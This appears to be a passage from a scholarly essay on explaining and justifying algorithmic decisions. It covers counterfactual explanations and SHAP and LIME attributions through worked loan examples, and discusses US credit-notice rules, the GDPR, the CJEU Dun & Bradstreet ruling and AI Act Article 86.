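Babic and colleagues take those written reasons as their model for algorithms. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the service will test it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. An appeal court likewise asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and usually ignores what may really have moved the judge.

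Babic and colleagues' main case is a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think Tom should get a moral argument for the way the queue distributes benefits and harms, rather than a software-generated list of the inputs that supposedly counted against him. The argument might refer to how urgently patients need a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long they would live afterwards, and it might rule out any use of race. They conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is reliable and its owners can justify it in this way.

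One of Babic and colleagues' own examples makes that conclusion doubtful. They imagine a simple organ-allocation rule that is fair except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars, and they argue that understanding such a rule would make people trust it less. But if nobody could inspect the rule, the hospital might offer an excellent justification based on need and survival, and patients would have no reason to suspect that their cars affected their chances. Babic and colleagues also accept that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A forum needs some evidence that the system in use is the one the deployer is justifying.

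Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that accountability requires justification and that justification requires explanation, so the kind of justification needed by whoever is holding the decision-maker to account should determine the kind of explanation. If a regulator wants a lender to defend its whole procedure, the lender has to explain its commercial aims and design choices. A technical account of one loan refusal would contribute little, and Gillis and Simons worry that it could distract from those aims and choices.

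Scholars also disagree about who should receive the account. Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation, arguing that people need to understand decisions about themselves to stand up for their own interests. Lazar argues for a duty to the whole political community. Under Lazar's "publicity requirement", reasonably competent members of that community must be able to tell whether those in power are following the proper rules and have the right to that power. Lazar imagines a state that governs well but whose citizens cannot possibly find this out, and argues that its power would not be legitimate.

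Lazar regards the two positions as complementary, and the lending case suggests why. A satisfactory explanation of one refusal cannot show the applicant whether the lender treats similar applicants alike. A public report could show that, but might not help the applicant challenge the refusal.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models but giving people reasons by explaining the decision rather than the model. This depends on how the organisation divides the work between the model and its staff. If an opaque model flags documents that may be forged, and a loan officer investigates and finds a false payslip, the officer can explain refusing the loan without mentioning the model. If the model instead recommends refusal and the officer merely checks the recommendation, the officer may have no independent reason to give. Buijsman would avoid this second arrangement for high-risk decisions, which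 would rule out many of the uses that save deployers the most labour.

Technical methods can describe why one person got a result or how a model weighs its inputs, but Pamuk, who writes about governments, wants officials to justify what they told the system to optimise, how they trained it and how it affects different groups. Pamuk calls this a system-level justification and prefers it to counterfactual explanations, which focus on what the individual should change. The standards for judging these justifications come from political debate, so officials may appeal to contested values but must defend them in public. This partly answers Lechterman's worry that accountability cannot supply its own standards, because the public can work them out while questioning officials.

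Pamuk illustrates the idea with the algorithm that assigned A-level grades, the British school-leaving results, after the government cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm, which Pamuk notes was not machine learning, used each school's past results and the ranking of students within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the largest reductions. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law. But the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, so the public could connect the unequal results to officials' choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

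Pamuk contrasts this with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to estimate a child's risk of maltreatment. The county published much of its data and methodology and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool discriminates against Black or poor families. In Pamuk's view, county officials have never properly defended the tool's trade-offs in a forum accessible to those families.

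The circumstances may have contributed to the contrast, along with the type of explanation. Students across the country received their grades together and could compare them with what they had expected. Families deal with a child-welfare office one at a time and may never learn of each other. A good justification gives the public something to judge, but people also need to know that others share their grievance.

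### Tracing an outcome to a stage or a component

Even if everyone agrees that a system is unjustified, they may not know where the fault arose, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. Researchers have developed methods to locate which part of the process made a difference.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, divide a model's training into stages and define the effect of a stage as

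effect = performance of the actual model − performance the model would have had without that stage

If a model scores 0.9 on some measure and would have scored 0.6 without the stage, the stage's effect is 0.3. Developers could find the 0.6 by retraining the model without the stage, but that takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the effect from records of the original training. Training consists of many small updates to the weights. For each update in the stage, they approximate how later updates would have carried that change forward, and how much the resulting difference in the final weights alters the model's performance. The stage's score is the sum of these performance differences over all its updates.

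They checked the estimates against models they did retrain. For handwritten digits, the average correlation was 0.95. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that classified online comments as toxic or not, but from 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of celebrities.

Words for race, gender or religion often appear in toxic comments, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. In a test on the comments, the method identified the training stages that had most strengthened this association, and retraining without those stages weakened it. A developer could use the same information to correct a model, so the method can help with control as well as accountability.

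The limit on the method's error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, so the method is most reliable for late stages. This is a drawback for large language models, which learn most of what they know in the first stage, often at a different company from the deployer. In the experiment on comments, Zhang and colleagues examined only the later adaptation of an existing model. The method also needs detailed training records, and applying it to the largest models remains an open problem.

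*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces outcomes to the components of a running system. It studies recommender systems, which choose the films or products that a website shows. In its setup, nine programs, called routes, each nominate up to 200 items. In one version, another program merges the nominations and keeps 200, and a final program ranks those and displays the top ten.

In an example from Li and colleagues, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th for one user, too low to appear. One of the routes had never nominated the film, and switching that route off made no difference. Li and colleagues then switched off three other routes instead, and the film still did not appear. When they switched off the first route as well, the film rose to sixth. That route had been supporting competing films, but the other three had hidden its effect.

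The method counts a route as responsible if it becomes decisive in this way. It replays every combination of switches (512 for nine routes) and finds k, the smallest number of other changes needed to make the route decisive. The route's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), so a route that needs three other changes scores 1/4.

Li and colleagues examined 258,809 cases in which an item that a user later chose had either made the top ten or missed it. Depending on the data and the version of the system, between 4% and 16% of cases had at least one responsible component. When a component was responsible, switching off only that component failed to reveal this more than 92% of the time. For at least 89% of the items left out, no permitted combination of switches would have brought the item into the top ten, so the cause lay outside the components examined.

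The forum has to decide in advance which components count and what changing them means, much as Poechhacker and Kacianka had to choose between three diagrams of the Uber car. Responsibility also depends on the system's design. Changing how the system combined nominations changed the outcome (whether an item appeared) in at most 2.4% of cases, but it considerably changed which routes were responsible for items not appearing.

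Li and colleagues say that their method does not determine intent, blame or liability. The route that kept *Mary Poppins* out was recommending other films, as its engineers built it to do. Similarly, if Zhang and colleagues' method traces an error to a stage with mislabelled data, the score cannot show whether the people who labelled the data had time to check their work, or whether a manager knew about the mistakes and released the model anyway. An investigator would have to ask them, but would know which team to question first.

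## What can people do with an explanation of a decision about them?

An investigator can question a company's engineers for weeks, but a refused applicant usually gets a letter with a line or two of reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three uses for an explanation in that position: understanding the decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change to get a better result next time.

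Each use calls for different information. An applicant can understand a refusal, at least roughly, after learning that the lender looked at income, years in the job and debt. To contest it, the applicant has to find a mistake in the data or a criterion that the lender had no right to use. To reverse it, the applicant needs a target and a realistic way of reaching it. If the data are accurate and the criteria are lawful, the applicant may have nothing to contest but could still qualify next year. An applicant refused because of race has strong grounds for a complaint but nothing they can change to qualify.

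### Finding the nearest successful application

People can learn from a counterfactual explanation which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Neither the lender nor the applicant needs to know how the model works internally.

To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

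λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The program repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ, which give the squared term more weight, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Searches from different starting points can produce different altered applications.

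The applicant from the earlier example, with an income of 40 (in thousands), two years in the job and a debt of 10, scored 1.4 below the threshold of 3. Raising income by 35 adds 0.04 × 35 = 1.4, which is enough. Clearing the debt adds only 1.0, but clearing it and earning 10 more adds 1.4. Staying in the job for another 2.8 years also adds 1.4.

Which of these changes is the smallest depends on how d compares thousands of pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that the input typically varies:

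d(x, x′) = the sum, over all inputs k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the lender finds the median income in its data, measures how far each borrower's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change to an input counts as smaller the more borrowers differ on that input. This measure also tends to favour answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

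Suppose two lenders use the same formula but have different borrowers. The deviations for income, years and debt are 10, 2 and 5 at lender A, and 20, 1 and 10 at lender B.

| Change that brings the score to 3 | Distance at lender A | Distance at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 35 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Another 2.8 years in the job | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Debt cleared and income up by 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Lender A would tell the applicant to wait, and lender B would recommend clearing the debt and earning a little more. Neither calculation accounts for whether the applicant has any savings or needs the money this month. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) therefore call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. They would rather measure a change by the money, effort or time it takes,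 but these differ from person to person and the lender rarely knows them.

A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical recommendations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they measured distance without scaling, the method changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the scaled distance, the recommendations were plausible and changed only the exam score and, for some students, race.

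### Evidence of a mistake or of discrimination

The law-school results also gave some students grounds for a complaint. For both Black students in the example, the smallest change that would have given them an average predicted grade was to have a higher exam score and be white. The students could not make that change, but it proves that the network's predictions depended on race.

The explanations for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an omission is not evidence that race was irrelevant, and that counterfactuals cannot replace statistics about how a system treats different groups.

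The two aims can even conflict. A lender that wants its advice to be useful will leave out anything the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues point out that this could hide the fact that a decision was based largely on race, and lead the applicant to believe the outcome was under their control.

Counterfactuals are better at exposing mistakes in the data. In the earlier example, a credit agency wrongly reported an applicant's debt of 5 as 15. If the lender says that a debt of 10 would have been low enough, the applicant will see that the lender's figure is wrong. Without such a clue, a person might have to check every record a company holds about them, which Wachter and colleagues note could be tens of thousands. But the lender could just as truthfully say that an income of 62.5 instead of 50 would have been enough, which would give the applicant no reason to suspect the debt figure.

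### When people follow the advice and still fail

Advice about a single input assumes that people can change it while everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues use a job change to show how this assumption can fail, and it fails in the same way with the lending formula. Suppose the lender tells the first applicant that an income of 75 would be enough, and the applicant finds a new job that pays exactly that. Years in the job, which the lender never mentioned, fall from two to zero, so the score is 3.0 + 0 − 1.0 = 2.0 and the lender refuses again.

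Staying in the old job for two more years would lower the required income to 50, so the applicant would need a raise of 10 instead of 35.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested calculating changes to income and career together. They did not want to require a full account of how each input affects the others, because one would be hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Leaving out that account is reasonable if people are checking their data for errors, since correcting a debt figure does not change how long anyone has held a job, but less so if they plan their careers around the result.

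Other assumptions concern the model. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could end up worse off. Lenders choose an interest rate as well as whether to lend. An applicant may work towards the income a lender has named without realising that it will only get them an expensive loan, and that they would have needed to pay off debt to get a cheaper one.

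The model may also change while the applicant is working towards the target. Suppose the lender retrains it during a recession and the weight on income falls from 0.04 to 0.03. A year after the refusal, the applicant is still in the same job and earns 75. The old formula would have given a score of 3.5, but the new one gives 2.25 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.75.

*ElliCE* (2026) addresses part of this problem by producing more durable advice. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and a change that satisfies one may fail under another. The method approximates the set of these models and looks for changes that would succeed under all the models in the approximation. The resulting advice can be more demanding. To succeed at either weight, with everything else unchanged, the applicant would need to earn 60 more instead of 35. The method also doesn't guarantee that the advice will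 hold after a recession, which changes the data themselves.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead promise, by contract, to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This moves the risk from the applicant to the lender, which may have to lend to people whom its latest model would reject. The deadline would limit that risk, and the contract would give the lender a reason to advise applicants more carefully.

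### Who chooses the advice

A decision usually has several truthful counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose between them. Barocas and colleagues think this choice gives the lender a new kind of power, even though people often present explanations as a way to return power to applicants. The lender could choose the advice that suits the applicant best, or name the income that would qualify them for its most profitable interest rate.

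Even a well-meaning lender would have trouble choosing which explanation to give. It does not know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to return to college. It could collect more data to find out, perhaps from social media, but that would invade the applicant's privacy for the sake of their autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. People tell their lawyers such things, but lenders, unlike lawyers, have no legal duty to act in their clients' interest.

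A lender can instead let applicants choose which change to make, by offering several counterfactuals or a tool that recalculates the result as people alter their details, such as Credit Karma's score simulator. However, each answer reveals something about the model. An applicant told that either a raise of 35 thousand or 2.8 more years in the job would be enough can work out that the lender values a year in the job as much as 12.5 thousand of income. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist such tools if they fear that people will copy the model or manipulate their scores. But as Cofone argued, not every change that raises a score is manipulation.

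Barocas and colleagues propose that companies should at least have to disclose how they select their explanations. This would give regulators something to check. They also suggest exploring a more demanding requirement, a legal duty to give explanations in the recipient's best interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. This might be awkward for a lender, which would have to put the applicant's interests first when explaining a refusal but could put its own first when deciding whether to lend. Finally, they propose studying what people do after they receive an explanation, particularly which actions have worked for others in similar circumstances.

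Pamuk raises an objection that better advice would not remove. Telling a person how to get a different result gives them the power to bring it about, but it also gives the adviser power over their behaviour. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as arriving on time for appointments, stopping drinking or moving to another home. The parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way of questioning whether moving home had anything to do with the child's safety.

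Social workers already make demands like these, so Pamuk has to show that the algorithm makes things worse. One difference is that parents can argue with a social worker. Pamuk adds that an algorithm's demands are less likely to make sense to the people who must meet them. Pamuk also argues that when people comply, the algorithm's predictions become more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

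The claim about accuracy is doubtful. If a model relies on something that merely accompanies good outcomes, such as the smart clothes in Kroll's example, people who copy it will make the model's predictions less accurate. Barocas and colleagues expect that lenders may have to retrain their models if many borrowers act on the same advice. The point about dependence is stronger, but withholding the advice would not make the parents freer, because they would face the same decision and know less about how to change it. Pamuk accepts that correct advice increases what people can achieve, but objects to an agency that offers it and never has to defend its demands.

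### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit decades before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. Barocas and colleagues described the rules as they stood in 2019. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation required a lender that turned someone down to send an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The regulation's sample form included reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

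The official guidance suggested two ways for a lender to choose the reasons. The lender could name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who had only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose the people who only just pass our lender's test have, on average, an income of 60, four years in the job and a debt of 14. These contribute 2.4, 2.0 and −1.4 points to their score, compared with 1.6, 1.0 and −1.0 for the refused applicant. The applicant is one point behind on years in the job and 0.8 behind on income, but ahead on debt, so the notice would name length of employment and income. Under Lender B's counterfactual, the same applicant would start by clearing the debt.

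Both explanations are accurate, but they serve different purposes. A principal reason shows what counted most against the applicant, which someone needs to know to judge whether the refusal was fair, while the counterfactual shows what would be easiest to change, at least by the lender's measure. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a law against discrimination, so its emphasis on the main reasons makes sense.

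The notices were too vague to help much with either purpose. A lender could write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. Barocas and colleagues also found it unclear whether companies used the methods in the guidance. Still, the regulation required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. A European court has since decided what a similar requirement means for an automated score.

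### The ten-euro phone contract

The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. Its Article 22, as it stood in February 2025, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relied on a contract or on consent, the person could put their side of the case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitled them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

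The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR created no legally binding right to an explanation, but argued that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of the law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

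The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more.

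In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. The ruling became final, but CK still did not get her explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision in another court.

That court noticed strong signs that the company's account was untrue. The information the company had given CK, including the score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

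The court appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required the company to disclose.

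The phone operator had refused CK, while Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied an assessment. The law still applied to Dun & Bradstreet, as a law firm's briefing on the case explains (Arthur Cox, 2025), because of an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA. In that case, the CJEU had held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex its system is, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it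 enough for a company to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had recommended.

A counterfactual would have helped CK only if the company had calculated it from the assessment that led to her refusal. If the company had used the assessment that showed she had good credit, the answer would have been meaningless. The words "actually applied" guard against this. According to the CJEU, if there were two different results, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the unfavourable one.

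The ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests in that case. Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. CK may therefore never see the formula or the list of other people's scores. But the court or authority can compare them with what the company told her, which CK could not have done with an explanation alone.

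Arthur Cox suggests that companies can reduce the risk of having to reveal their secrets by preparing simple explanations in advance. This is sensible if the explanations are true, but an authority that accepts false ones without asking for the underlying material may not find out. In CK's case, the discrepancy came to light because she pursued a dispute over a small phone contract through several courts. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she first won, and according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still had to settle the dispute.

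### A right that covers human decisions too

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone. If a loan officer seriously considers a model's score before deciding, Article 22 may not cover the applicant. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

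It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date the AI Act became generally applicable. A few days earlier, an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services. The amended *Article 113* applies the postponement to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, places Article 86 in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus does not seem to have moved its start date.

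But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can claim an explanation before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in an annex to the Act, which already includes credit scoring. Unless a court or the legislature settles the question, an applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 can expect this dispute.

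### Rules for people who write explanations

European law requires explanations to be intelligible, clear and meaningful, but leaves companies to work out how to write them. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested whether more detailed instructions would help. Their 124 participants were graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software, and most had worked as software engineers or data scientists. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for an imaginary phone-based device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can damage sight.

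The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies to follow. Some were a single sentence that called for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. Others added a detailed list of requirements, including that any text for untrained users should be at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14). Some policies said their purpose was to protect people's dignity, some said it was to help people work with the AI, and the rest gave no purpose.

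The researchers then checked how well each design met the requirements. Of the 124 participants, 82% reported the model's accuracy and 68% explained individual results in a way that at least an expert could follow. Only 2% wrote explanations that the researchers considered clear and accessible to the intended users. The detailed policy made no detectable difference to clarity (p = 0.97). It led more participants to mention the device's limitations and how to report problems, but most still left these out. The stated purpose had almost no effect.

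The participants were technically capable. Almost all used standard software to highlight the parts of the photograph that had influenced the result, a form of feature attribution. Many then presented the highlighted image without explaining how to read it, although 81% had said they were designing for doctors, nurses or other medical professionals and 48% for patients. A patient would have needed to know what a score of 3 means, how likely it is to be wrong and whether to see a doctor. Participants also overestimated how accessible their writing was. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who offered evidence that their language was accessible.

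A company's developers would probably know more about their users than these students, who had no training in eye disease or in talking to patients. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves rather than showing them to patients or nurses. Even so, a result of 2% leaves much room for improvement. Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that written policy also needs training or enforcement, and some participants suggested outside audits.

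Every version of the policy required participants to identify the person or organisation responsible for the system, but almost none did, so a patient who wanted to challenge a result would not have known whom to ask. Technical language did not cause this failure.

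## Should a complex model be explained afterwards or replaced by a readable one?

The highlights on the eye photographs came from feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one output. A lender can use the same technique to tell an applicant which facts counted most against them. It works on almost any model, so the lender can keep a neural network and still give reasons. Some critics would rather the lender replace the network with a model people can read.

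### A simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is almost straight.

To explain how a model classified an email, the program first makes many altered copies of the email by deleting words at random. It runs the model on each copy and records the output. Then it looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few words, that makes this total as small as possible:

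the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output for a copy and g(z) is the simple model's output. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to copies farther from the original email, where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The simple model's own weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure might have released the program, and it would have failed on posts from anywhere else.

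Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method's limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding patches of the picture will not reveal that. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the case, no weighted sum will fit it well, although the program can measure and report how poor the fit is. The explanation also depends on σ, because a small value restricts it to nearly identical cases and a large one averages over more varied ones.

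### Dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the main alternative to LIME, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, to divide a model's output among its inputs.

The simplest version starts from a baseline, such as an average applicant. The program replaces the baseline's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. The order of the replacements can affect the result, so it averages over every possible order. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

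φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of the other inputs, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose our lender also deducts one point from anyone whose income is below 50 and whose debt is above 5. The baseline applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 5, and the real applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The deduction applies only after the program has changed both values, so the program attributes it to whichever one it changes second. Income and debt each come second in half of the orders, so each receives an average of −0.5 for the deduction.

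Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the credit has three properties they considered desirable. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The calculation takes a lot of computing because the number of sets doubles with every input, from 8 with three inputs to more than a billion with thirty, so the software usually estimates the answer from a sample.

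For a weighted sum like our lender's formula without the extra deduction, the order doesn't matter. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value.

### Two correct reasons for one refusal

The lender could compare the refused applicant (income 40, two years in the job, debt 10, score 1.6) with an average applicant or with one who barely qualified for a loan.

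| Baseline | Income | Years in the job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant: income 60, 4 years, debt 5, score 3.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Borderline approved applicant: income 50, 2 years, debt 0, score 3.0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

In the first row, the main reason for the low score is a short time in the job. In the second row it is debt, and time in the job plays no part. Both calculations are correct and use the same formula and applicant, but one compares the applicant with the average and the other with a successful applicant. The American guidance on refusal notices gave lenders a similar choice.

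Using zero as the reference value for every input is hardly neutral, because nobody applies for a loan with no income and no job. Against that reference, income contributes +1.6, years in the job +1.0 and debt −1.0, so debt is the only factor that counts against the applicant. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

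SHAP usually averages over a sample of records instead of using a single baseline. The problem remains because repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations for the same person and model, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attribution methods are not unreliable just because their results depend on the baseline. Each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the results should differ, and the fault lies with anyone who omits the baseline or presents one attribution as the only correct one. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to an applicant whose letter says only "length of employment", because the applicant cannot tell from the letter that the lender chose a baseline.

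### When the lender has something to lose

Whether that choice is harmful depends on who makes it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, a developer looking for faults in their own program, like the one that sorted posts about religion, wants the most revealing explanation available. In an adversarial setting, a lender whose applicant may sue would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

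The lender can get one without lying. It chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the data with which the method compares each applicant. Bordt and colleagues found that each of these choices can change the explanation:

- They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals put the ninth on top.
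- In a set of German credit records with 20 inputs per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- They trained a simple model and a complex one on data about diabetes. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- In an artificial example with two groups of people, they compared one person first with their own group and then with everybody. Almost all the credit moved from one input to another.

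Other researchers have shown that a company can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so that they hide a discriminatory rule.

A regulator would struggle to object to either row of the table above, because both would pass if it repeated the arithmetic. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason to check an explanation against. The regulator must be able to run the model to find out whether the explanation has any connection with it. But then it can test the model's decisions for discrimination directly and no longer needs the lender's explanations.

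That argument is convincing for regulators but less so for applicants, who cannot run the model. They may need a clue from the lender, such as the debt figure that exposed a credit agency's mistake. A law could also limit lenders' choices by requiring them all to use the same explanation method and to compare refused applicants with the average approved one. Bordt and colleagues are right that mathematics does not single out one baseline, but a law could still set one, as it does with speed limits, and lenders could then be found in breach of it. Lenders would still choose their own models, however, and that choice also affects the explanations.

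### What an attribution leaves out

Even with an agreed baseline, an applicant could easily misread the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that if years in the job contributed +2.0 to a score, it does not follow that staying longer would raise the score further.

Imagine two new lenders that both compare an applicant who has spent four years in a job with someone who has just started. At the first, each year adds 0.5 points, so four years are worth 2.0. At the second, the points rise to 2.5 after three years and then fall by 0.5 a year, so four years are also worth 2.0. Both lenders report that tenure contributed +2.0. A fifth year would raise the applicant's tenure points to 2.5 at the first lender and lower them to 1.5 at the second.

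Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for every possible value of the contribution, as long as the models can be moderately complex, which neural networks are. Their theorem covers any method whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and that treats an input separately if it does not interact with the others. SHAP meets both conditions. In the worst case, someone who uses such a method to decide whether to increase or decrease an input can do no better than guess.

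The theorem does not apply to our original lender's formula because it is a plain weighted sum. An applicant who knows this and the baseline can divide a contribution of −0.8 by an income gap of −20 to recover the weight of 0.04. But they still could not learn from the zero for years in the job in the second row that another year is worth half a point.

A theorem about the worst case may not apply to ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five standard tables of data, including one on credit approval, and on three sets of images. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

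They suggest deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn what a fifth year would do, the lender can enter five years and look at the score. Broader questions need more runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, at least nine times in ten, whether a small change to ten inputs matters, provided the output can't change too abruptly. For people who want a different decision, this is a reason to prefer counterfactual explanations, which come from running the model, to attributions.

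Another difficulty is that retraining can change which inputs a model relies on when those inputs overlap. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information, so a lender that retrains with a different random starting point may get an equally accurate model that relies on one instead of the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no overall ranking of such inputs can be true to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

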